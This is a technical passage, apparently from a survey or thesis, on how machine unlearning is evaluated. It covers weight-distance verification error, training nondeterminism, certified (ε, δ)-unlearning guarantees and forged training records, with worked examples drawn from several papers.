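The seed does not control rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time, so the same training step can give slightly different gradients in two runs.

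*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) measured the effect of these differences. It proposes a way for developers to prove that they trained a model themselves. They hand over weights saved during the run and a record of the batches, and a verifier repeats parts of the run to check that the weights come out nearly the same. The verifier needs a tolerance, which depends on how far apart the final weights of honest runs can be.

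The researchers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs each, or about 78,000 steps. Two runs with different initial weights and batches ended with weights that were, on average, 71.4 apart for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. They then repeated the ResNet-20 run with the same initial weights and the same batches.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Distance | Share of the seed-to-seed distance |
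|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each repeated from the saved weights | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Whole run repeated, with deterministic operations | 40.6 | 0.569 |
| Whole run repeated | 68.2 | 0.955 |
| New initial weights and new batches | 71.4 | 1 |

Fixing the initial weights and the batches removed less than 5% of the distance. Noise from the hardware and low-level software was enough to make two otherwise identical runs end almost as far apart as unrelated ones. Using only deterministic operations, which give repeatable results, removed 43% of the distance, but it slowed training a lot and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50, probably because PyTorch's deterministic operations do not cover the main source of randomness in that network. The experiment changes the initial weights and the batch order together, so it does not show how much each contributes.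 It also does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

*Proof-of-Learning* also offers a theoretical explanation. If every step adds independent noise, the entropy of the run, a measure of how many courses it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. But this result covers the whole sequence of weights, and the final weights need not spread out in the same way. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the noise from earlier steps, so the spread of the final weight soon settles at a fixed level while the number of possible sequences keeps growing. The measured distances are better evidence than the theorem of how far apart the final weights end up, and they show that neural networks do not behave like the one-weight model.

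### How small differences grow

The analysis by Qiao and colleagues, described earlier, helps explain why. Each SGD step multiplies a small gap between two runs by about $I - \eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian. In the one-weight model $H$ is 1, so the gap shrinks. A neural network's loss also curves downwards in some directions, where $H$ is negative and the gap grows. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, so a rounding difference of 0.0000001 grows to about 0.001 after 100 steps and to 19 after 200. Real curvature changes as the weights move, so the growth is not steady, but a short period of it can be enough for two runs to end with different weights.

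Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small changes during an early "chaotic" phase of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different minima of the loss. The effect of such changes weakened quickly as training went on. They measured the divergence by ℓ2 distance and by loss barrier, before and after aligning the hidden units, and by comparing the networks' internal activations.

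Deleting a training example slightly changes the average gradient of one early batch. If that batch falls in the chaotic phase, retraining may produce a model far from the original. A researcher could fix every random choice, retrain from the first step without one ordinary photograph, and still find a large distance between the two models. Most of that distance would come from the instability of early training, and very little from what the model learned from the photograph.

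Sharing an early checkpoint avoids most of this, because the two runs separate only after the chaotic phase. Two copies of ResNet-20 had to share the first 3% of training, and two copies of ResNet-50 the first 20%, which probably reflects how long that phase lasts in each network. *Proof-of-Learning* found the same pattern in distances. The error was smaller when the verifier restarted from weights saved about once per epoch than over a whole run with deterministic operations.

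Thudi and colleagues could measure small verification errors because most of their retrained models branched from the original run well into training. They acknowledge that rounding can still lead two runs with the same starting weights and data to different final weights, which makes any single retrained model a noisy reference. A useful control would be to repeat the original run from the checkpoint with no data removed. The distance between the final weights of the two runs is the measurement noise, and researchers can't interpret a verification error smaller than that.

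### Three retrained models and one original

*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested weight distance with several independently retrained models. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a server averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. A client that withdraws wants the shared model to forget its data.

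Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, then dropped one client and retrained three models on the other nine clients' data. Their federated experiments generally used three epochs per client per round, the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0001.

| Model | Accuracy on its training data | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on the dropped client's data |
|---|---|---|---|
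| Original | 95.01% | 76.08% | 99.37% |
| Retrained, first | 95.60% | 73.96% | 79.06% |
| Retrained, second | 95.81% | 74.52% | 80.28% |
| Retrained, third | 96.02% | 75.31% | 80.49% |

The first retrained model was 141.757 from the original model in weight space and 141.913 from the second retrained model, so it was slightly closer to the model that had trained on the dropped client's data than to the other retrained model. A developer who ignored the unlearning request and returned the original model would get as good a verification error as one who retrained. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.1055 for both pairs, so it didn't distinguish them. Cosine similarity is 1 for weight lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and it was close to 0 between the retrained models.

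The deletion clearly changed the models' behaviour, although the distances did not reflect it. As the last column shows, the original model classified almost all of the dropped client's images correctly, while the retrained models classified 79% to 80% of them correctly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that metrics based on parameter distance are not effective for evaluating unlearning. Their one experiment, on one architecture, shows that such a metric can fail when the reference is retrained independently. Their conclusion is too broad because they did not test references that share a checkpoint, or models whose loss has a single minimum, such as the logistic regression models in the DeltaGrad tests.

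Much of the 141.9 distance may have existed before training. Wei and colleagues say they use Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that sets the size of a layer's random starting weights according to its number of inputs. The textbook version would put two untrained ResNet18 networks about 139 apart, while PyTorch's default version, which uses smaller weights, would put them about 57 apart. If Wei and colleagues used the textbook version, the distance mostly reflects differences between random starting weights that training barely changed.

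They also examined the loss on the shortest path between the original and a retrained model and found that the two lie in different basins (separate regions of low loss). They infer that unlearning is closer to partial retraining than to a small adjustment. But independent runs usually end in different basins whether or not anyone removes data, and another retrained model might lie in the same basin as the original.

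### Why the deletion disappears

A short calculation shows why the distances were almost the same. Treat the weights $w'$ of a retrained model as a random list of numbers. Let $\mu$ be its average over all the runs that could have happened, and let $T$ be the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the weights. $T$ is also the average squared distance from a retrained model to $\mu$. For two retrained models $w'_1$ and $w'_2$,

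$$\lVert w'_1 - w'_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert w'_1 - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert w'_2 - \mu \rVert^2 - 2\,(w'_1 - \mu)\cdot(w'_2 - \mu)$$

The first two terms each average $T$, and the last averages 0 because the runs are independent. The average squared distance is therefore $2T$, so two retrained models are typically about $\sqrt{2T}$ apart.

Now suppose that training on the forget set as well shifts the average weights from $\mu$ to $\mu + \delta$ and leaves the total variance unchanged. The same steps give the average squared distance between an original and a retrained model:

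$$2T + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The squared length of the shift is added to the squared seed-to-seed distance, $2T$, so a shift much shorter than that distance barely changes the total. With a seed-to-seed distance of 141.9, $2T$ is about 20,136. A shift of length 5 adds 25 to it, which raises the distance from 141.9 to 141.99. A shift of 20 raises it to 143.3, and a shift of 50 raises it to 150.5.

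The two distances that Wei and colleagues reported differ by 0.156, in the wrong direction. Raising the distance by that much would take a shift of about 6.7, so chance differences between pairs of models can hide a shift of at least that size. A single distance of this kind therefore can't show whether one client's data has a large or small effect on the average weights.

### The best score belongs to a useless network

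The same calculation gives the average squared verification error of any unlearned model $w''$ against a retrained model from an independent run:

$$\lVert w'' - \mu \rVert^2 + T$$

Verification error depends on how close the unlearned model is to $\mu$, the average of all retrained weights. A perfect method returns a model that could have come from retraining, so the first term is $T$ on average and the verification error is about 141.9 in this example. A method that returns $\mu$ itself has the lowest possible error. Its distance from a typical retrained model is $\sqrt{T}$, about 100.3, which is 29% lower than the error of real retraining.

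But the network with weights $\mu$ is useless. The initial weights of all hidden units in a layer are drawn from the same distribution, so by permutation symmetry the units all have the same average weights. In the averaged network, they therefore all compute the same thing, and a layer of 512 units can do no more than a layer of one. The network with two hidden units from the previous section is a small example. Suppose half of all retrained models are that network and the other half are its swapped copy. Their average is the midpoint between the two and gives a different output from both, yet it is only about 2.5 from each, while they are 5.1 from each other.

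The cosine similarities in Wei's experiment suggest that the average of all retrained models, $\mu$, was even less useful there. The average dot product of two independent retrained models is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$, so if their cosine similarity is close to 0, $\mu$ must be short compared with the models' weight vectors. In that case, $\mu$ is not far from a network whose weights are all 0.

A method can therefore improve its score by shrinking the weights. If $\mu$ is close to 0, halving every weight of the original model lowers the average verification error from about 142 to 112. Some networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales the convolution's outputs to a standard size. In these networks, a developer can improve the score without any unlearning by halving the convolution weights and adjusting the stored scaling statistics, which leaves the model's outputs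 unchanged.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to remove the randomness is to give the retrained model the same initial weights, data order and random draws as the original. Fixing the seed is not enough, because the generator shuffles a shorter list of examples into a different order. The researcher has to save the original order and skip the deleted examples, as DeltaGrad and *Unrolling SGD* do. The batches also have to keep their original boundaries. Suppose the order is 1 to 9 in batches of three, and a researcher deletes example 2. If the program refills the batches, they become (1, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7) and (8, 9), and every batch changes. If the first batch shrinks to (1, 3), the others stay the same.

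Even a careful set-up leaves rounding noise, which accounted for most of the seed-to-seed distance in the ResNet-20 test. The result also shows only how close the unlearned model came to one retrained model chosen to resemble the original. A model retrained from a new seed would be equally valid but would score badly on this test.

Averaging the distances to ten retrained models gives a steadier estimate, but its typical value is still $\sqrt{2T}$ plus a small contribution from the shift. Averaging the ten models' weights and measuring the distance to the result gives the useless network an even larger advantage. In Wei's example, a new retrained model would be about 105 from the averaged weights, and $\mu$ would be about 32 from them.

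Averages work better as statistics for comparing groups of models. The method in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, for instance, aligns the hidden units, compresses the weights to a few numbers and averages those within each period of the training data, but never uses an average as a network. It needed ten seeds per period, which came to 350 models for one dataset and 560 for the other. An unlearning researcher could likewise compare the average of many original models with the average of many retrained ones. In Wei's example, this would take about 800 models of each kind to make the random part of the difference as short as a shift of 5. Estimating the random part and subtracting it could reduce that number, but for a large model even a few dozen retraining runs would defeat the purpose of unlearning.

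A third remedy is to divide the distance by the seed-to-seed distance from the same experiment, as *Proof-of-Learning* does. This puts results on a common scale by correcting for network size and training recipe. Size distorts raw distances, as with the ResNet18 and ViT scores, and recipes matter too. The ResNet18 networks that Andreou and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs ended about 32 from their retrained references, compared with 142 for Wei's ResNet18.

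The meaning of the ratio depends on the reference. *Proof-of-Learning* compares runs that start from the same saved weights, so a ratio near 0 is good and a ratio near 1 suggests two unrelated models. When the reference is an independently retrained model, perfect unlearning gives a ratio of about 1. A much lower value suggests that the method moved the weights towards the average or that the runs were not independent. Normalisation can't recover a signal that the raw distance has lost. For example, Wei's original model, with no unlearning, has a ratio of 0.999.

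### When training happens in stages

The differences between retrained models discussed so far come from chance, but the order of training stages also affects the result. Developers train language models in stages, for example first on general text, then on following instructions, then on safety. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied what this means for local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest of these, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set by moving the weights in the opposite direction to SGD. The target is a model whose predictions match those of a retrained model, but the difficulty starts in the weights.

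Their theorem covers linear regression with more weights than training examples. Two models train on the same two datasets, one in the order A then B and the other in the order B then A, and at each stage a penalty keeps the weights close to those from the stage before. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after $t$ steps is

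$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of the $k$ forget examples. The correct answers cancel out, because both models subtract the same ones. This is the earlier rule for a gap between two runs with the sign reversed. Ordinary training on this kind of loss shrinks the gap, so gradient ascent widens it. The part of the gap that lies along the forget examples grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the two models' predictions on new data also move apart exponentially. Past some number of steps, at least one of them must be further from the retrained model than any tolerance set in advance.

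The theorem has less bearing on practical unlearning than this may suggest. Suppose a model has a single weight, its loss is the squared difference between weight and example, and it unlearns an example of 10 by gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 10 by 1.1. Two models that start at 2.0 and 2.1 are 11.7 apart after 50 steps, as the theorem predicts. But by then the first has moved to about −929 and the second to about −917, so both are far from any sensible retrained model. In this setting, long gradient ascent ruins almost any model, whatever its history. The order of training matters in practice only if it makes a difference within the first few steps, before the collapse, and the theorem does not establish whether it does.

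Yu and colleagues tested it on five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three of these always came in the same order, but the refusal stage could come first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusal data for one epoch with gradient ascent, Negative Preference Optimization, or its simpler variant SimNPO. Retraining without the refusal stage follows the same three stages in all four cases, so the four models have the same retraining recipe as their target. If they behave very differently after unlearning, they can't all have matched it.

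The models behaved differently depending on the order of their training stages. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, varied by more than 20% between orders. With gradient ascent on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the reported change ranged from −0.225 to +0.059. In all but one case, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage came last. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by only 2.9 when it came last.

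This second pattern is the stronger evidence because it recurs across models and methods. A likely reason is that later stages had already partly overwritten the earlier refusal training, so the models were in different states before unlearning began. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that diverged despite nearly identical starting predictions. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because no order was consistently best, and some of the variation may be chance, since seeds alone can make a difference. Repeating each order with several seeds would separate the effect of order from the effect of the seed.

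In a smaller test on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the training order also affected how much else the model forgot. Yu and colleagues trained the model on two wordings of each unsafe answer and on a refusal, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. In four orders only that wording became less likely, and in the other two the second wording did too.

Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can be local, ignore the training history, and match retraining for every model it might receive, all at once. Their argument does not cover methods that also use the retain set, training designed to make later deletion easier, or certified unlearning. It also means that a researcher measuring weight distance must retrain the reference model in the original order of stages, because the retain set alone does not determine what retraining produces. That order is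 often unknown for a model that someone else trained.

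## When does a weight distance support a guarantee?

Neural networks trained from different seeds end up with weights that are far apart because their loss has many minima. Some simpler models have a loss with a single minimum, so training to convergence gives the same weights regardless of seed or example order. For these models, a short proof bounds how far the weights can move when a data point is deleted, so developers don't need to retrain to find the bound. They can then turn it into a guarantee by adding random noise to the weights.

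### How far one example can move the minimum

Suppose the loss is the average of $n$ separate losses, one for each training example. Two constants limit the effect of a deletion:

- $L$ is the greatest length that the gradient of one example's loss can have. It limits how hard a single example can pull on the weights.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, at any setting of the weights.

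A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. The loss in regularised logistic regression is strongly convex because it includes a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, with $\lambda > 0$.

At the minimum $w^*$, the $n$ gradients add up to zero. Without the deleted example, the other $n-1$ gradients add up to a vector as long as the deleted one, so their average has length at most $L/(n-1)$. With a curvature of at least $\lambda$, a gradient of length $g$ means that the minimum is at most $g/\lambda$ away. The new minimum $w^*_{-}$ therefore satisfies

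$$\lVert w^* - w^*_{-} \rVert_2 \le \frac{L}{\lambda (n-1)}$$

A model whose single weight is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 has the weight 4. With half the squared difference as the loss, $\lambda$ is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The other three gradients add up to 6 and average 2, and the weight moves by exactly 2 when the 10 is deleted. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proved a slightly looser limit, $2L/(\lambda n)$, which also covers adding a point.

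For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, $L$ is 2 when the weights are within $1/\lambda$ of zero, which is always true at the minimum. With 100,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.01$, deleting one example moves the minimum by at most 0.002.

A single best answer is not enough for a guarantee without a finite $L$. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly with a fixed margin. With one weight $w$ and positive examples only, the condition is $wx \ge 1$ for each example $x$. If one example is 0.01 and all the others are 1, then $w = 100$. Deleting the 0.01 changes $w$ to 1, even if there are a million others. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for this kind of model if it receives only the trained model and the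 forget set.

### What the guarantee promises

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned and the retrained model to have the same distribution. The approximate version, (ε, δ)-unlearning, allows a small difference. For every dataset $D$, every forget set $F$ and every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. In words, unlearning may make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as retraining would, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. When both numbers are 0, the definition is that of exact unlearning.

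The definition limits what any attack can achieve. Let $S$ be the set of models for which an attacker concludes that a certain patient's record was in the training data. If the attacker reaches that conclusion for 10% of retrained models, then with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ they reach it for at most about 16.5% of unlearned models.

A small weight distance does not by itself hide whether a model trained on a deleted example. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear regression in which each example has a feature that no other example uses. If the weights start at zero, a feature's weight becomes non-zero only if the model trained on the example with that feature. If an approximate method leaves a weight of 0.001 where retraining would leave 0, the verification error is only 0.001, but anyone who reads the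 weights can tell that the example was in the training data.

### Turning a distance into noise

Random noise can hide such a trace. Suppose someone has proved that the unlearned weights are always within a distance $\Delta$ of the retrained ones. The developer adds independent bell-shaped noise to every weight before releasing the model, and would do the same after retraining. The following standard deviation is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning:

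$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This formula comes from the Gaussian mechanism in differential privacy. It applies for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, and Qiao and colleagues cite a later version for larger values.

With $\Delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the square root is 4.84 and $\sigma$ is about 0.097, nearly ten times $\Delta$. For a model with one weight, the released value comes from one of two bell curves with centres 0.01 apart and standard deviation $\sigma$. The heights of the curves differ by a factor of more than $e^{0.5}$ only at values about 4.9 standard deviations or more from the centre, and fewer than one in a million draws land there.

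The formula does not contain the number of weights $d$. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, only the noisy weights' position along the line between the two models can help an attacker tell them apart. But the developer doesn't know the direction of that line without the retrained model, so every weight needs noise. The noise vector's length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a million weights that is about 97, which is 9,700 times the distance it has to hide.

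This is one reason why guarantees are hard to obtain for large networks. The other is that $\Delta$ must be a proven limit on the distance, not a distance measured between two models. No useful limit is known for ordinary network training. Even if the average distance of 68.2 between repeats of the same ResNet-20 run were a limit, the formula would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 660 to every weight.

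### A check that needs no retrained model

In logistic regression, a developer could skip the unlearning step and add enough noise to the original weights to cover the largest possible shift. In the earlier example that shift is at most 0.002, so $\sigma$ would be 0.019, and a model with 1,000 weights would receive a noise vector about 0.6 long. An unlearning step that brings the weights closer to the new minimum reduces the noise needed.

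Guo and colleagues use a single Newton step, which treats the loss as a quadratic bowl and jumps to its lowest point:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the deleted example's gradient at $w^*$, including its share of the penalty, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss on the retain set. When 10 is deleted from the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, $g$ is −6 and $H$ is 3, so the step gives $4 - 2 = 2$. This is exactly the retrained model, because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, the step lands close to the minimum but not on it.

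The gradient residual, which is the gradient of the retain-set loss at $w^-$, is zero only at the retrained model. Dividing its norm by the smallest curvature of that loss gives an upper bound on the verification error. The norm can be bounded without retraining, using the update $H^{-1}g$ and the retained inputs. On MNIST, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound that holds for any dataset, though still well above the true residual.

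The direction of the residual could still reveal something about the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues draw a random vector $b$ before training and add $b \cdot w$ to the loss. If the residual after a deletion is $u$, the unlearned model exactly minimizes the loss with $b - u$ in place of $b$. When $u$ is small compared with the typical size of $b$, the vector $b - u$ would have been almost as likely a draw as $b$, so an observer cannot tell which one the developer drew.

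If each entry of $b$ has a standard deviation $\sigma_b$, the guarantee holds until the residuals add up to more than $\varepsilon\sigma_b / \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, and then the developer must retrain. The experiments use $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, which makes this limit about $0.23\,\sigma_b$. Removing an oddly shaped digit adds more to the total than removing a typical one, because odd digits have more influence on the weights.

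In one test, Guo and colleagues classified scenes with a linear model on top of a large network that others had trained on public images. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The guarantee covers only the linear model, so it assumes that the forget set was not used to train the network underneath. Guo and colleagues say that their method cannot handle non-convex losses.

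### Long sequences of deletions

Errors that accumulate over many deletions eventually force a developer to retrain. Neel and colleagues avoid this accumulation with full-batch gradient descent. After each request, they start from the current weights and take a fixed number of steps on the updated dataset. On a $\lambda$-strongly convex loss whose curvature is at most $M$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most $(M-\lambda)/(M+\lambda)$. Each deletion moves the minimum slightly, and the steps make up most of that shift, so the error stays below a fixed level however many requests arrive.

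In the logistic regression example, $M$ is 0.26 and the factor is 0.926. By the formula, 100 steps per request keep the unlearned weights within about 0.000007 of the retrained ones. The noise vector for 1,000 weights is then about 0.002 long, compared with 0.6 for noise alone. The developer has to keep a secret copy of the weights without noise, to use as the starting point for the next request.

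The proof assumes a finite $L$ and a positive $\lambda$. Both can hold only if the weights stay within a bounded region, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit as the weights move away from the minimum. If a loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty to make it strongly convex. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but moves the minimum further from the one the developer wanted.

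Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021) defined deletion capacity as the number of examples a developer can delete before the model becomes noticeably worse on new data. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) restate their results in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*. For a model with $d$ weights trained on $n$ examples, a Newton-style step that uses stored statistics instead of the whole dataset can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ examples. Training with differential privacy, which hides every example from the start and needs no work at deletion time, allows only about $n/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, these are a tenth and a hundredth of the dataset. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined exactly how many deletions differential privacy allows.

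The difference comes from the weight distance. Suriyakumar and Wilson show that after $m$ deletions the original minimum is within $mL/(\lambda n)$ of the retrained one, while their Newton-style update comes within a constant times $m^2/n^2$. With $L$, $\lambda$ and the other parameters in the bounds set to 1, deleting ten of 100,000 examples gives bounds of 0.0001 and 0.00000003.

Their paper also describes a failure that affects every approximate method proposed up to then. Developers often choose the penalty strength by cross-validation, training the model with several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out examples best. The deleted examples influenced that choice, so retraining without them might select a different penalty and reach a different minimum. The bound would then limit the distance to the wrong model.

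### Guarantees for neural networks

The proofs above fail for neural networks, where the loss has no positive $\lambda$. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) limits the distance directly instead of deriving $\Delta$ from the loss. The method shrinks the original model's weight vector to a length of at most $C_0$. A retrained model treated the same way is then at most $2C_0$ away, regardless of the architecture or training method.

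Adding all the noise at once would destroy the model. With $C_0 = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the noise vector for a million weights has length about 19,000, while the model's weight vector has length at most 1. Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over $T$ steps of training on the retain set. At each step they clip the gradient to length at most $C_1$, update the weights and add noise. With a suitably small learning rate, the noise needed per step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

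Splitting the noise across steps does not reduce the total. By the method's simplified formula, the total is about twice what it would be if the noise were added all at once, though a tighter calculation is used in practice. The method can work only if training on the retain set repairs the damage between steps. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports a test in which this repair failed. The accuracy of a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% when noisy training began, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

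Dolgova and Stich also explain why a guarantee this general requires so much computation. It holds for any starting weights within the radius, including those of an untrained network. If $T$ noisy steps reliably produced an accurate model from the original weights, they would do so almost as reliably from random ones, and the developer could retrain from scratch in $T$ steps. The method therefore cannot guarantee both good accuracy and much less computation than retraining.

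Dolgova and Stich propose two changes. The first is to divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. With 100 equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is a tenth as long for the same $\sigma$, although each block uses up part of the total $\varepsilon$. The second is to replace $2C_0$ with a high-probability bound on the distance between the original and retrained weights when both training runs share their random choices, which makes that distance part of the certificate. The two changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the experiments use an estimate of the distance, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and the ResNet-20 result suggests that shared random choices don't always keep two runs close.

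Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, add noise only once, at the end. Their preferred method returns to a checkpoint saved during the original run and trains from there on the retain set. They prove an upper bound on the average distance to a retrained model, assuming that the two runs share as many batches as possible. For a convex loss, the bound is proportional to the number of training steps before the checkpoint, so it shrinks as the method rewinds further. For a general loss, it grows exponentially with the length of training.

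Suppose one of 50,000 examples is deleted, the learning rate is 0.01, gradients have length at most 1, and the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between weights. If training takes 1,000 steps and the developer rewinds 500 of them, the limit on the weight distance is 0.0002 for a convex loss and 0.83 for a loss that may not be convex. If training takes 2,000 steps and the developer rewinds 1,000, the limits are 0.0004 and about 17,600.

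Using an average instead of a strict limit also requires more noise. If the average distance is $\Sigma$, the distance can exceed $\Sigma/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the noise has to cover distances up to $\Sigma/\delta$. With an average distance of 0.01, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Mu and Klabjan's formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 9,700 per weight, compared with 0.097 for a strict limit of 0.01, although they call the loss in $\delta$ small. For strongly convex losses, they also limit the average squared distance, which reduces the standard deviation to about 31.

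The experiments also measured weight distances without noise. On hospital records, rewinding brought a small network closer to the retrained one, while continuing from the final weights moved it away from both the original and the retrained model. On a set of face photographs, rewinding a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on the forget set but hardly changed its distance to the retrained model.

The two methods also give different guarantees. Mu and Klabjan compare the unlearned model with a retrained model plus noise. Koloskova and colleagues compare it with a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noisy training, which Mu and Klabjan consider a weaker guarantee. Neither guarantee ensures that the model performs well. As Radić and colleagues point out, an algorithm that ignored its input and always drew its output from the same distribution would perfectly satisfy a guarantee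 of the second kind.

### When the distance is already zero

In their paper on auditable definitions, Thudi and colleagues argue that even a distance of zero between the unlearned and retrained models does not prove that unlearning took place. An SGD step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, and two different batches can have almost the same average gradient. There may therefore be a training record that never mentions the deleted example but passes through the same weights, within a small error, as the run that used it. A developer could keep the original model, present such a record, and claim to have unlearned the example.

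Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a model trained without the data cannot define unlearning, because the same weights can count as both trained and not trained on a point. The argument applies to a definition that requires only that retraining could have produced these weights. It is weaker against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which depends on how likely retraining was to produce them. They answer that changing the probabilities used to choose batches in the second run can make the two distributions match as well. But this changes the training algorithm, and the definition compares unlearning with one fixed algorithm.

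Later papers questioned how often such records exist. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step, and the conditions held at every checkpoint sampled. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024) argues that the known substitutions leave errors larger than normal rounding noise, which an auditor could detect by repeating the steps. These results suggest that faking a record for a deep network is harder than it first appeared. They don't restore the definition, because exact coincidences occur in simple models. For example, the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is the same with and without the 2.

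Radić and colleagues examine the reverse problem, in which two datasets give the same model but need different models after the same deletion. Suppose training returns the smallest positive example as the model. The datasets {3, 5} and {3, 9} both give 3, but after the 3 is deleted, the first should give 5 and the second 9. A method that receives only the model and the forget set gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must get at least one wrong. To support deletions of up to $m$ examples, such a model would have to store roughly $m$ times as much information about its data as ordinary training does. The alternative is to keep the retain set or other records, as Guo, Neel and Koloskova and their colleagues do.

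### What the guarantee attaches to

Suppose a developer has proved the limit $\Delta = 0.01$ for a model with a million weights and adds the noise calculated above. If someone then retrains, adds fresh noise and measures the distance between the two released models, this verification error will be about 137, because the two noise vectors are independent and each is about 97 long. The guarantee still holds, although the verification error is thousands of times larger than $\Delta$. In Guo's regression example, the verification error is 0.001 and there is no guarantee.

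The guarantee depends on a limit on the weight distance before noise is added, and that limit must hold for every dataset and forget set the guarantee claims to cover. Measuring one pair of weight vectors cannot establish the limit or the noise, because both are properties of the algorithm. In certified unlearning, the developer chooses the noise and knows its size, whereas the argument in Corollary 1 relied on hardware noise that nobody had measured.

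The proof also assumes that the developer ran the algorithm as described. Thudi and colleagues note that certified methods need a separate check for this, since the released weights do not show whether the developer clipped the model, drew the noise properly or left the deleted data out of the later steps. They suggest verifiable computation, where the developer proves that a particular program produced the result.

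## Does distance from the original model measure forgetting?

Verification error measures how close an unlearned model comes to a retrained one. Some researchers instead measure how far the unlearned model has moved from the original one. With $w_o$ for the original model's weights, the distance is

$$m = \lVert w'' - w_o \rVert_2$$

A good method should have a small verification error, but on this view it should have a large $m$. The developer already has both models and so can calculate $m$ without retraining.

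In the earlier example of a model that is the mean of its data, $m$ was 1.5, which did not show whether the method had moved the weight by the right amount. The argument for using $m$ comes from relearning, which is when further training of an unlearned model brings back the removed knowledge. Some methods seem to hide knowledge with a small change to the weights, which a little more training can undo. If the weights have moved a long way, the knowledge should be harder to restore.

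Any model can learn from further training, so a relearning test needs a retrained model as a control. *UNO* (2025) gives unlearned image generators and a retrained one the same extra training, then compares how often each produces the forgotten class. Every unlearned model produced it less often than the retrained one on MNIST but more often on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. If $m$ predicted such results, a developer could skip both the test and the retraining.

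### Forgotten images that come back

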